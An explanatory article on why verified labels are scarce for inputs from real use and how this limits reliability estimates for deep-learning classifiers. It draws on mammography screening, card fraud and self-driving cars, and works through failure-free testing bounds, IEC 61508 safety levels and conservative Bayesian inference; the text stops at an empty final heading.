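# Scarce test labels and reliability estimates for deep-learning classifiers

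## What a reliability figure for a classifier measures, and why it needs correct labels

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "diseased" or "healthy" for a medical scan. A deep-learning classifier does this with a neural network, a numerical function with many parameters, which training adjusts using examples with known answers. The answer attached to an example is its label. A classifier's reliability depends on how often it is wrong in the setting where people use it, and engineers usually express it as a probability. Computing that probability requires correct labels for inputs from that setting.

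Correct labels can cost far more than the inputs. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, describe a hospital that wants to adopt a network for reading MRI images. A foreign supplier trained the network on proprietary data, so the hospital has to test it on images from local patients and scanners. Those images are easy to collect, but finding out whether a growth is malignant can take expert readers, laboratory work and sometimes a biopsy.

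In a much simplified, invented example, a hospital of this kind has 100,000 scans, of which 1,000 show disease. The model flags 1,800 scans as diseased, and 900 of those flags are correct.

| | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 98,100 | 98,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The model therefore raises 900 false alarms and misses 100 cases, for a total of 1,000 errors. The hospital's tester knows only the totals in the right-hand column, which come from running the model and counting its flags. The tester can obtain at most 1,000 verified labels.

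### Ground truth, reference labels and oracles

The ground truth for a scan is the correct answer, whether or not anyone has recorded it. The reference label is the recorded answer that evaluators treat as the ground truth when they test the classifier. If a biopsy needle misses a tumour, the reference label is "healthy" even though the ground truth is "diseased".

Official vocabularies tend to merge the recorded label with the fact behind it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard, defines "ground truth" as the value attached to an item of labelled data, with a note that this value need not match the real world. The US FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* gives "ground truth" as a synonym for "reference standard", the best available method for establishing the true state of the thing under examination. Both usages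 describe the record, whereas a reliability figure concerns the fact itself.

In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct, such as a person, a laboratory test, a later outcome or another program. The oracle problem is the difficulty of making that decision. *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them* (Liem and Panichella, 2020) explains that for an ordinary program, a developer writes down the expected output and compares it with the actual one. A classifier needs a dataset of correct answers before training can start, so there seems to be no oracle problem during training and evaluation. The problem returns as soon as the classifier receives an input from outside the dataset.

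The dataset itself is not a safe oracle either. In the 2012 competition set of ImageNet, a large photograph collection that researchers have long used to compare vision models, each image has only one label out of 1,000. Liem and Panichella point out that the classes include both "laptop" and "notebook". A model can therefore name the object correctly and still disagree with the label. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) states more generally that the data serve as the oracle in machine learning but do not always represent the problem correctly.

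### The probability of misclassification per input

A classifier's error rate depends on which inputs it receives. The standard treatment of this point in software engineering is Musa's *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993), which defines an operational profile as a quantitative description of how people will use a system. For a classifier, the profile is a probability distribution, Op(x), which gives the chance that x is the next input.

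Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, build their reliability measure on this profile. They call it the probability of misclassification per input, or pmi, and write it as λ. For a countable set of inputs it is

λ = Σ Op(x) · 1[model(x) ≠ truth(x)]

where the sum runs over every possible input. The bracketed term equals 1 when the model's answer differs from the ground truth and 0 when the two agree. (For continuous inputs an integral replaces the sum.) An error on a common kind of input adds a lot to λ, and an error on an input that nobody will ever submit adds nothing. If the hospital's 100,000 scans stand for the whole profile, each has weight 1/100,000. The bracket equals 1 for 1,000 of them, so λ is 1%.

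Safety engineers already had a nearly identical measure, the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a system fails when it receives a random demand. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 uses it. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) treats the two measures as equivalent once the profile is fixed and every error counts as one failure. Probability of failure on demand suits systems that act only when needed, such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear plant. Flight control software runs continuously, so its engineers count failures per unit of time instead. The on-demand measure also suits an image classifier, because each image is a demand.

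The figure can also be read as the long-run share of failures over independently selected demands. Two scans of one patient taken minutes apart may not be independent, because whatever caused an error on the first will probably cause one on the second. The formula also assumes that each input has one correct answer. Where competent people would label the same image differently, even the best possible classifier has some error, which statisticians call the Bayes error.

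A pmi counts every error equally, however dangerous. A rule that calls every scan healthy would also make 1,000 errors at this hospital and have a pmi of 1%, though it would never find a case of disease. A measure that counts only the dangerous errors, here missed disease, separates the two, giving the model 0.1% and the rule 1%. This narrower measure needs ground truth just as much as the full one.

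### What unlabelled data leave open

The two factors in the formula require different evidence. Op(x) concerns only the inputs, so a tester can estimate it from a large collection of unlabelled inputs from use, called an operational dataset. Zhao and colleagues regard building such a dataset as tractable engineering for this reason, although fitting a probability distribution to high-dimensional data like images remains hard. A tester who only wants λ can often avoid the fitting, because inputs picked at random from the operational dataset appear about as often as they would under the profile. Li and colleagues use this simple random sampling as their baseline. The tester labels the picked inputs, and the share that the model gets right is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy in use, meaning that the estimate is correct on average over repeated samples. How far a single estimate can be from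 the true accuracy depends on the sample size.

The second factor compares model(x) with truth(x). Running the model on all 100,000 scans takes little effort, but it gives only model(x). Two hospitals could have the same scans and the same model outputs, with every output right at the first and wrong at the second. The pmi would be 0% at the first and 100% at the second, but the tester's unlabelled files would be identical, so more unlabelled scans would not help the tester tell the two cases apart.

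Outside knowledge about the ground truth helps. Suppose an epidemiologist tells the tester that exactly 1,000 of the scans are diseased, but not which ones. If t of the 1,800 flags are correct, the model has made 1,800 − t false alarms and missed 1,000 − t cases, for a total of 2,800 − 2t errors. Since t lies between 0 and 1,000, the pmi must lie between 0.8% and 2.8%. This is much narrower than the range of 0% to 100% without that knowledge, but it depends entirely on the epidemiologist's number being right.

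### When test-set accuracy is the reliability in use

Developers normally report accuracy on a held-out test set, which is labelled data that they did not use for training. This helps detect a model that has merely memorised its training examples. But the test set comes from the same dataset as the training data, so it may not resemble the data the classifier receives in use.

Let Q(x) be the distribution that supplied the test set. The error rate on that set estimates Σ Q(x) · 1[model(x) ≠ truth(x)], which is the formula for λ with Q in place of Op. If the test set is drawn from the operational profile, this sum equals λ. Otherwise the two are equal only by chance, for instance if the model errs equally often on the inputs that Q over-represents and on those it under-represents. Zhao and colleagues explicitly assume in their method that the dataset matches the profile, and they warn that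 this assumption may well fail. Developers usually collect training data in balanced proportions so that the model performs well on every class, and they often do not yet know the future profile.

The hospital example shows how much class balance alone can change an error rate. If the supplier tested the model on 500 diseased and 500 healthy scans, and its error rate within each class was the same as at the hospital, it would miss 10% of the diseased scans, or 50. At the hospital it wrongly flags 900 of 99,000 healthy scans, or 0.91%, so it would wrongly flag four or five of the 500 healthy ones. The supplier would report an error rate of about 5.5%, more than five times the hospital's 1%, even with every test label correct. A larger balanced test would still give about 5.5%, with less random variation.

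The mismatch can also make a model look more reliable than it is. If a supplier discards blurred scans from its archive, those scans get zero weight in the reliability estimate, whatever share of the hospital's work they make up.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) addresses a problem with the same structure, in networks that detect targets in radar echoes. The training and validation data both come from the training-stage distribution, while the echoes in deployment have no labels. The validation error therefore measures performance under training-stage conditions, and the error rate in deployment must be estimated separately.

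The problem is older than deep learning. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) reports that the reliability of a large industrial system in its beta test, a trial before full release, differed from what its engineers expected from the modelling. It attributes this to a difference in operational profile. A background paper in the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) therefore recommends that testers characterise the population of uses, including rare and exceptional ones, before sampling from it. It also calls service in the field the best test information, free apart from the cost of collecting it. This is only partly true for classifiers, because a false alarm, unlike a crash, isn't obvious to the user. It looks like any other flagged scan until somebody checks the patient.

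### Confidence scores and calibration

Most deep-learning classifiers assign a probability to every class, say 0.97 for "diseased" and 0.03 for "healthy", and predict the class with the highest probability. That probability is the confidence score. Calibration is the agreement between these scores and how often the predictions are right. Among predictions with a score of 0.97, for example, 97% should be correct. The FDA glossary gives a medical example, in which about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% probability of breast cancer have it.

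If the scores were calibrated on the operational profile, the tester could compute the pmi without labels by averaging one minus the confidence score over the unlabelled scans. But checking calibration takes labels, and whether scores are calibrated depends on the population. On the supplier's balanced test, the model flags 450 of the 500 diseased scans and four or five of the healthy ones, so 99% of its flags are right. A score of 0.99 on each flag would be well calibrated there. At the hospital, where disease is rare, only half of the same model's flags are right, so the same scores would overstate the accuracy of its flags by 49 percentage points.

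Li and colleagues found this weakness in experiments that used confidence scores to choose which inputs to label. The approach worked very well when the model suited its operating context, but its advantage dropped drastically when the model did not, which is when a hospital most needs a test. They explain that a model that predicts poorly in a new setting also produces unreliable confidence scores.

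### Finding faults and estimating reliability

The tester could use the 1,000 labels for either debug testing or operational testing. Debug testing, or fault-finding, looks for inputs that the model gets wrong, usually so that developers can repair it. Operational testing estimates how often the model will be wrong in use. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines both goals for a fixed labelling budget. Debug testing aims to select the subset of inputs on which the model's accuracy is lowest, while operational testing aims to select the subset on which its accuracy is closest to its accuracy on the whole operational set.

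At the hospital, a tester looking for faults might well label 1,000 of the flagged scans and would find about 500 errors. Using that error rate as a reliability figure would give a pmi of 50%. The sample would also contain none of the 100 missed cases, because the model did not flag them. A random sample of 1,000 scans from the full collection would contain about ten errors, giving an estimate close to the correct pmi of 1%.

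Zhang and colleagues measured the same conflict on real models, including a small network that reads handwritten digits with 94.86% accuracy on 10,000 test images. They selected images for labelling in several ways, using 50 to 200 labels, and averaged the results. Selecting the images the network was least certain about uncovered about 69 errors, compared with about 7 for random selection. But the accuracy estimate from the uncertain images was off by 52 percentage points, compared with 0.75 for the random ones. The better a selection method is at finding errors, the less its raw error count reflects reliability in ordinary use, unless the tester corrects for the selection method.

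Finding many faults does not guarantee much improvement in use either. Removing a fault lowers λ only by the profile weight of the inputs it affected. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) cites an older study of conventional software in which about a third of the bugs would each have taken some 5,000 years of normal running to appear. A team could spend its whole budget on bugs like those and leave its users no better off. However, a developer who wants errors to use for repairs would prefer tests that find many of them, since ten errors from 1,000 biopsies give little to work with.

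## Why inputs from real use arrive without verified labels

The most familiar reason why inputs from real use lack verified labels is the cost of labeling. But for many inputs, more money would not help, because the correct answer does not exist yet, will never exist, or is in a record that the tester is not allowed to open.

### Labels that take experts or procedures

Labelling medical images can take a lot of work, as it does in Norway's breast screening programme. Two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and score each breast from 1 to 5. If either gives a score of 2 or higher, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for further assessment. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 117,709 examinations from two centres in the programme in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. Finding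 737 cancers took 235,418 readings (two per examination), or about 319 per cancer, plus the consensus meetings and 3,808 recalls. About four out of five recalls found no cancer. The programme does this work to care for patients, so researchers get the labels as a by-product, but a tester who needed labels for another set of images would have to pay for the work.

Two expert readings don't verify that a woman is healthy. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites data from the German programme for 2011 to 2016, in which screening detected only 69.9% to 71.7% of cancers despite double reading. A biopsy can't confirm a "healthy" reading either, because a doctor needs a suspicious spot to aim the needle at, so the only practical check is to wait and see whether cancer is diagnosed later.

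### Answers that arrive late

Larsen and colleagues waited 24 months after a negative examination to see whether doctors diagnosed an interval cancer, meaning one that appears between screening rounds. A large trial takes longer. The Swedish MASAI trial compared AI-supported screening with ordinary double reading in 105,915 women, who joined between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the interval-cancer results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, three years after the last woman joined.

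Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its label the blind period. It lasts days or weeks in card fraud, months to years in insurance claims, and sometimes years in clinical prediction. Loan labels can also take years, because a borrower can default in the last month of the term. A lender who wants labels sooner has to pick an earlier cut-off and label everyone who has kept up payments until then a good borrower.

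The delay in getting labels is best measured for card fraud. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) measured how long after the first fraud a card was blocked in a real detection system. Only 1% of the compromised cards were blocked within an hour and 30% within a day, and most of the rest took up to a week or ten days. Investigators have to confirm a fraud before they block the card, and there are few investigators. Cardholders report some frauds weeks later.

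These delays make an early error rate too low. Of 1,000 cards that eventually prove compromised, the bank will have blocked about 300 after one day. If it computes its model's error rate then and treats every unconfirmed payment as genuine, it will count any fraud the model missed on the other 700 cards as a correct answer. The measured delays also leave out fraud that nobody ever found. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that some customers rarely check their statements, so a missed fraud on such a card may keep the label "genuine" permanently.

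Online shops often take their fraud labels from chargebacks, in which the bank that issued the card refunds the cardholder. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) explains that these labels arrive late because the cardholder must first notice the payment and then dispute it. According to Solozobov, payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model. A company that replaced its model every month would be using its fifth by the time the first one's labels were complete. Because banks also need time to check and approve a new model, six months or more can pass between the first sign of a problem and its confirmation.

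### Answers that the decision prevents

Some labels never arrive because the organisation acted on the prediction. A lender that turns down an applicant will not find out whether that person would have repaid. If a bank blocks a payment, no chargeback can follow, because no money has moved. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that raises a small, fixed number of alerts per day. Investigators check and label those payments, while the others get no label from this process. Labels that exist for only some inputs, depending on the input, the decision or the true label itself, are called selective labels, and an error rate computed from them alone can be badly biased.

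Larsen and colleagues ran a commercial AI model, Transpara, on stored mammograms from Norway. Its newer version gave the highest of its ten risk scores to 12,605 examinations, but radiologists had recalled the woman after only 1,652 of them. In the other 10,953 cases, or 87%, nobody had investigated further at the time, so the label depends on whether a cancer came to light in the next two years. If the model correctly marked a tumour that took three years to cause symptoms, that would count as a false alarm.

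Acting on a prediction can also prevent anyone from learning whether it was correct. Suppose a hospital model correctly predicts that 100 patients will deteriorate, and prompt treatment prevents this in 80 of them. The records will then show 20 correct warnings and 80 false alarms, so the model will look less accurate as treatment improves. The ground truth is what would have happened without treatment, which nobody can observe once the patient has been treated. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, list this effect among the inherent limits of monitoring. It matters most for predictions about the future. If a model instead detects a tumour that is already present, a laboratory can still confirm the diagnosis after surgery.

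### Privacy limits

In other cases the correct label exists, but the tester has no right to see it or link it to the input. To match mammograms with later diagnoses, Larsen and colleagues needed ethics committee approval, a basis in European data protection law, and further grounds in Norwegian law on the cancer registry and health records. A foreign supplier would need its own legal basis to use the same diagnoses in its tests.

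Privacy rules can restrict the unlabelled inputs as well. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources on monitoring, ten of which reported privacy or data governance as a difficulty. In a typical case, a company's policies forbid it to send inputs to an outside monitoring service. An operational dataset is therefore easy to collect only if the law and the company's own rules allow it.

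### Questions on which experts disagree

More expert time does not always produce an agreed label. In the Norwegian study, 58 screen-detected cancers had a low or intermediate score from the older version of Transpara and the highest score from the newer one. In 23 of these cases, one radiologist had originally called the images normal while the other had seen something suspicious. Further assessment confirmed cancer in these 23 cases, but without it a tester would have had two conflicting labels from qualified readers for each one.

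Even a confirmed diagnosis sometimes leaves the correct label for an image open to dispute. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* describes how radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 women with interval cancers. They judged that the original readers had missed a visible cancer in 8 cases and that the images had shown no sign of it in 19. The remaining 19 had minimal signs, which the reviewers considered significant in 10 cases and non-specific in 9. All 46 readings of "healthy" were wrong if the correct label depends on whether the woman would develop cancer within two years, but far fewer were wrong if it depends on whether a competent reader should have recalled her.

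The same review compared the AI's markings with the true site of each cancer. The AI located 16 of the 46 cancers correctly, but in another 11 cases it gave a raised risk score but marked the wrong place. A tester who compared only the scores with the diagnoses could count those 11 as successes, so a label for the whole image is not enough if doctors will use the markings to decide where to look.

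### Rare failures

A good classifier makes few errors, so most labels only confirm that it was right. In the Norwegian study, the newer version of Transpara placed 80,483 examinations in its low-risk group, and 77 of them were from women who had a screen-detected or interval cancer. A tester who picked low-risk examinations at random would have to label about 1,045 of them, on average, to find one of these dangerous errors. Most of the 77 were interval cancers, so the tester would also need two years of follow-up for each examination.

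Rarity makes the other causes worse. When only 77 cases provide evidence about missed cancers, losing ten because patients moved away or nobody could link their records would remove 13% of that evidence. The same loss among the 80,406 uneventful examinations would make no practical difference.

### Silent failures and uneventful miles

When an ordinary program crashes, the user sees it and the system usually records it, so the failure comes with a label. In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues contrast this with silent failures, in which a machine-learning system keeps running and returns valid responses while its predictions get worse. The usual software measures, such as response time and availability, can stay normal.

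A silent failure may still be discovered if it harms someone who can identify the cause. A cardholder who sees a strange payment can complain to the bank, and a patient with a missed tumour will probably develop symptoms. But many errors have no visible effect because the larger system around the classifier keeps working. For example, a self-driving car's classifier might read a red traffic light as green in one camera image and correctly in the next, or the car might brake anyway because the vehicle ahead has stopped. The trip ends safely and the log contains no incident, even though the classifier made the kind of error that Zhao and colleagues single out as safety-critical.

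Miles driven do not provide verified labels for the classifier's inputs. If a car's camera takes ten images a second, an hour of driving produces 36,000 images. An uneventful hour is one observation about the whole car and doesn't verify the label of any image. An accident is hard to attribute to the classifier, since the brakes or another driver may have caused it.

Incident counts would be informative if the tester knew how often a classifier error leads to an incident. Suppose the classifier causes 5 incidents per million images. If one error in ten leads to an incident, the pmi is 50 per million, or 0.005%. If only one in a thousand does, the pmi is 0.5%, a hundred times higher. To find out which is right, the tester has to count the errors that caused no incident, which takes labelled images. Zhao and colleagues note a related weakness in reliability models for whole systems, which use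 operating data but usually ignore knowledge about the deep-learning components. Their example is Kalra and Paddock's 2016 work on test driving.

Cases handled in a hospital have the same limitation. In the MASAI trial, the AI assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and supported them as they read it. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group after two years, and 93 among 52,872 in the other group. These counts are good evidence about two ways of running a screening programme, but they don't give the AI's own error rate, because a radiologist can catch a tumour that the AI missed or dismiss one that it marked. Larsen and colleagues could assess the AI separately because they ran it on stored images and compared its scores with the outcomes.

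### Labels that expire

A label can remain correct but become less useful for estimating reliability. The Norwegian images date from 2009 to 2018, and all of them came from one type of mammography machine at two centres. When the newer version of Transpara became available for clinical use in December 2024, the images were at least six years old, and they provided little evidence of how the AI would perform on another manufacturer's machine. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use. A new site, new equipment or a change in the patient population can cause it.

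When the model changes, the diagnoses remain usable, provided that somebody kept the images and can run the new model on them, but the old record of which predictions were right does not carry over. The two versions of Transpara gave the highest score to almost the same number of interval cancers, 90 and 89 out of 200, but 23 cancers had moved up to the highest score and 24 had dropped out of it. A tester who had kept only the old version's results would have the wrong result for 47 of the 200 cancers. The newer version also gave its highest score to 963 of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, compared with 774 for the older one.

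Fraud labels can become outdated even if payments look the same as before. Solozobov points out that fraudsters change their methods while imitating the statistical pattern of legitimate payments. The bank cannot detect such a change by comparing old and new inputs, so it needs fresh labels, which arrive only after the blind period.

A tester who knows how common disease is at the hospital can easily correct part of the mismatch that balanced collections cause. Weighting the supplier's error rates, 10% on diseased scans and about 0.91% on healthy ones, by the hospital's shares of each, 1% and 99%, gives 0.1% + 0.9% = 1%, the correct pmi. But this works only if the error rate within each class is the same at the hospital. If the supplier's diseased scans mostly showed large tumours and the hospital sees mostly small ones, the 10% will be too low, and the tester needs labelled local scans to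 discover this.

Zhao and colleagues suggest keeping the weights current by building an operational dataset from earlier applications, simulations and expert judgement, and by updating the estimated profile from live inputs.

### What the reviews of monitoring found

The two reviews by Naveed and colleagues show how often people who monitor deployed models run into these problems. The reviews come from largely the same team, so they are not independent. Both cover academic papers and "gray literature", such as company websites and preprints.

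The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues covers 94 sources, 37 academic and 57 from gray literature. Fifteen report missing ground truth as a difficulty, which the review describes as labels that "arrive late, never, or are removed by corrective action". Only eight offer a way to deal with it. By comparison, 31 sources report trouble tracing a fault to its cause.

Only 15 of the 94 sources mention missing labels, but labels may also be unavailable in the other 79 cases. Many of the sources are websites for monitoring tools, whose vendors have little reason to discuss the problem. The eight approaches rely on proxies for accuracy, such as user behaviour, and how well these track the real error rate remains an open problem in the review. Evidence from actual use is generally limited. Of the 78 sources that present a tool or method, 45 contain no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate it in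 live production.

Naveed and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 studies, 100 from academic and 36 from gray literature, and checked whether each monitoring method needs ground truth while the system runs. About 52% of the academic studies and 36% of the gray ones use methods that need no labels, and another 42% of the gray ones use methods that need some. A method that needs no labels may measure something other than correctness, such as whether the inputs have changed. Methods that need labels can be impractical because labels arrive late, and the reviewers criticise one method for ignoring this delay.

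The 2026 review recommends checking proxies against real outcomes as they become available, using a sample of both flagged and unflagged cases.

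## How many correct labels a reliability claim needs

The tester at the hospital can obtain at most 1,000 verified labels. The reliability claim these labels can support depends on how many errors the tester finds, how the tester picked the scans, and what the tester already knew about the classifier. The arithmetic is simplest when the classifier makes no errors on the labeled scans.

### The failure-free rule

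Suppose a classifier's pmi is p, and a tester picks n inputs independently from the operational profile and labels them. The classifier gets each input right with probability 1 − p, so it gets all n right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After such a perfect result, the tester can rule out every value of p that would have made it very unlikely, say with a probability of at most α. The condition is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

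and taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p). With α = 5%, the smallest p that meets the condition is a 95% confidence bound on the pmi. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the tester needs roughly 3/p labels.

The safety standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each covering a band of probabilities of dangerous failure on demand. The right-hand column gives the number of labelled inputs a tester needs, with no misclassifications, for 95% confidence that the pmi is below the upper end of each band.

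| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Error-free labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 |

Passing such a test would not be enough to certify a classifier, because the standard also regulates how engineers develop the software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, but also states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. The bands are also meant for systems that receive few demands, whereas a car's classifier might process ten images a second. At that rate, a classifier with a pmi of 10⁻⁴ would give a wrong answer about every 17 minutes.

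If the hospital's model classified all 1,000 labelled scans correctly, the 95% upper bound on its pmi would be 0.3%, which is enough for SIL 2 but not for SIL 3. The 95% is a property of the testing procedure, meaning that a model with a pmi above the bound would get a perfect result at most 5% of the time. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, contrast this with Bayesian confidence, the probability that an assessor gives to the claim after seeing the results.

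A classifier has to be much better than the bound to have a good chance of passing. One with a pmi of 10⁻⁴, a tenth of the SIL 3 limit, would still have a 26% chance of making at least one error in 2,995 inputs. The rule also assumes that the model stays the same throughout the test and that every label is correct, since a wrong label can hide an error.

### Tests that reveal errors

If a random sample of 1,000 scans from the hospital contains ten errors, the estimated error rate is 1%, and the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.48% to 1.83%. A model with the lower error rate would make ten or more errors in 2.5% of such samples, and a model with the higher rate would make ten or fewer in 2.5%. The tester therefore cannot tell a model that errs on one scan in 200 from one that errs on one in 55. Labeling 10,000 scans and finding 100 errors would narrow the interval only to about 0.8% to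 1.2%, because its width is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the sample size.

A longer test can allow for errors. To show with 95% confidence that the pmi is below 10⁻³, a tester needs 2,995 labels with no errors, 4,742 with one, or about 6,300 with two. But the tester must choose one of these plans before starting. If a tester starts with 2,995 labels but is prepared to extend the test to 4,742 after finding one error, a classifier with a pmi of exactly 10⁻³ has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

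### Separate claims for classes and conditions

The hospital may also want a bound on the share of diseased scans that the model misses, and only diseased scans provide evidence about that share. To claim with 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than 1% of them, the tester needs 299 diseased scans, all correctly flagged. Since 1% of the hospital's scans show disease, a random sample would need about 29,900 scans to include 299 diseased ones. The 1,000 scans that the hospital can afford to label would include about ten. If the model flagged nine of ten, the exact 95% interval for its miss rate would run from 0.25% to 44.5%.

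Claims about separate conditions multiply the number of labels needed again. If the hospital has five types of scanner and wants a 1% bound for each class on each type, it needs ten claims and 2,990 error-free labels. But each claim has its own 5% risk of being wrong. A simple way to get 95% confidence in all ten together is to divide the 5% by ten, which raises the requirement to 528 labels per claim and 5,280 in total. Half of these, 2,640, would have to be diseased scans, and the hospital has only 1,000. Better ways of choosing inputs can reduce the number of labels needed, but they don't increase the supply of diseased scans.

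The records also have to show which kind of error occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows or blocks a self-driving car's planned movement. Their example log covers 50,000 decisions, with two unnecessary interventions and two missed ones. A less detailed log would show four errors without distinguishing the two kinds. They found that even a cautious analysis of such coarse data can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. Their calculations treat the labels as credible and do not account for uncertainty in them.

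### The limits of testing alone

The failure-free rule requires an impractical amount of testing when the required reliability is very high. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that the debate began for them with requirements of less than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for some safety-critical systems. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence would take about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years of testing on one machine. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, pointed out that engineers often cannot achieve such reliability and even more often cannot demonstrate it. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion that year in a paper on the "infeasibility" of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software.

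In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule to self-driving cars, with miles in place of labelled inputs. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. A maker would need 275 million miles without a fatal event to show with 95% confidence that its car is at least as safe as a human driver. Ground truth is easy to get in this case because road deaths rarely go unrecorded.

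In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) proposed a method that accounts for what engineers know about a car before road testing. If an assessor is already 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, the car needs only 69 million miles of testing. That rises to 476 million miles, more than the original rule requires, if the assessor is only 10% sure.

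### Replacing labels with prior evidence

The method is a form of Bayesian inference, in which an assessor starts with a prior distribution and updates it with the test results. The prior gives a probability to every possible range of the pmi. An assessor can rarely justify a complete distribution, yet its shape heavily affects the conclusion when a test reveals few or no errors. Conservative Bayesian inference therefore requires only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the pmi is at most 10⁻⁵". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method gives the result for the least favourable one.

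Let λ be the unknown pmi, θ the prior probability that λ is at most ε, and p the larger bound that the assessor wants to establish. After n correct answers, Bayes' theorem gives

P(λ ≤ p | n successes) = A / (A + B)

Here A is the sum of (1 − λ)ⁿ over values of λ up to p, weighted by their prior probabilities, and B is the same sum over values above p. The least favourable prior makes A as small and B as large as the assessor's belief allows.

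The probability θ belongs to values of λ no greater than ε. Since (1 − λ)ⁿ falls as λ grows, this part contributes least to A when all of it sits exactly at ε, where it contributes θ(1 − ε)ⁿ. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, belongs to values above ε. Any of it between ε and p would increase A, so the worst place for it is just above p, where it adds almost (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ to B. Therefore

P(λ ≤ p | n successes) ≥ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

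For 95% confidence, the first term in the denominator must be at least 19 times the second. With θ = 90%, ε = 10⁻⁵ and p = 10⁻⁴, this happens after 8,302 successes, compared with 29,956 under the failure-free rule. The saving depends strongly on θ:

| Prior confidence that the pmi is at most 10⁻⁵ | Error-free labels for 95% confidence in 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 8,300 |
| 75% | about 20,500 |
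| 50% | about 32,700 |
| 10% | about 57,100 |

If the prior confidence is below about 56%, the conservative method needs more labels than the failure-free rule. It also cannot support any bound smaller than ε, no matter how long the test is, because all of the favourable probability might lie exactly at ε.

### Where the 90% could come from

Ninety per cent confidence in a bound of 10⁻⁵ is a strong belief, because error-free testing alone would take about 230,000 labels to justify it. The assessor therefore saves about 21,700 labels by relying on knowledge that would take ten times as many to acquire by testing.

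The shorter test also gives less protection if the belief is wrong. A classifier with a pmi just above 10⁻⁴ would pass a test of 8,302 inputs 44% of the time, compared with 5% for the full test of 29,956.

For conventional software, the belief can come from how engineers built it. Salako and Zhao give the example of an assessor who is 90% confident in a bound of 10⁻³, partly because the developers had to meet the requirements for SIL 3. For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest using simulations and verifying simple backup systems that can stop the car safely without machine learning. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) likewise finds substantial advantages only when the car's design gives strong reason to expect safety before road testing. But such evidence concerns the whole car, and the reliability of an emergency brake is little evidence about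 the pmi of the classifier that processes the camera's images.

A neural network offers less to inspect. In their 2020 safety framework, Zhao and colleagues divide its error rate into the Bayes error, an approximation error from the choice of network design, and an estimation error from imperfect training. They propose using evidence from each stage of development to build confidence that the approximation and estimation errors are close to zero. They present this as an initial idea and concede that checks on individual inputs do not justify a safety claim for a whole system.

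In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) propose a more specific source for the prior, an assessment model that combines the operational profile with evidence of robustness. A network is robust if small changes to an input do not change its answer. That answer can still be wrong, so the assessor needs correct labels for the original inputs. The assessor must also keep these labels separate from those in the later test to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

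### Conservative priors after an error

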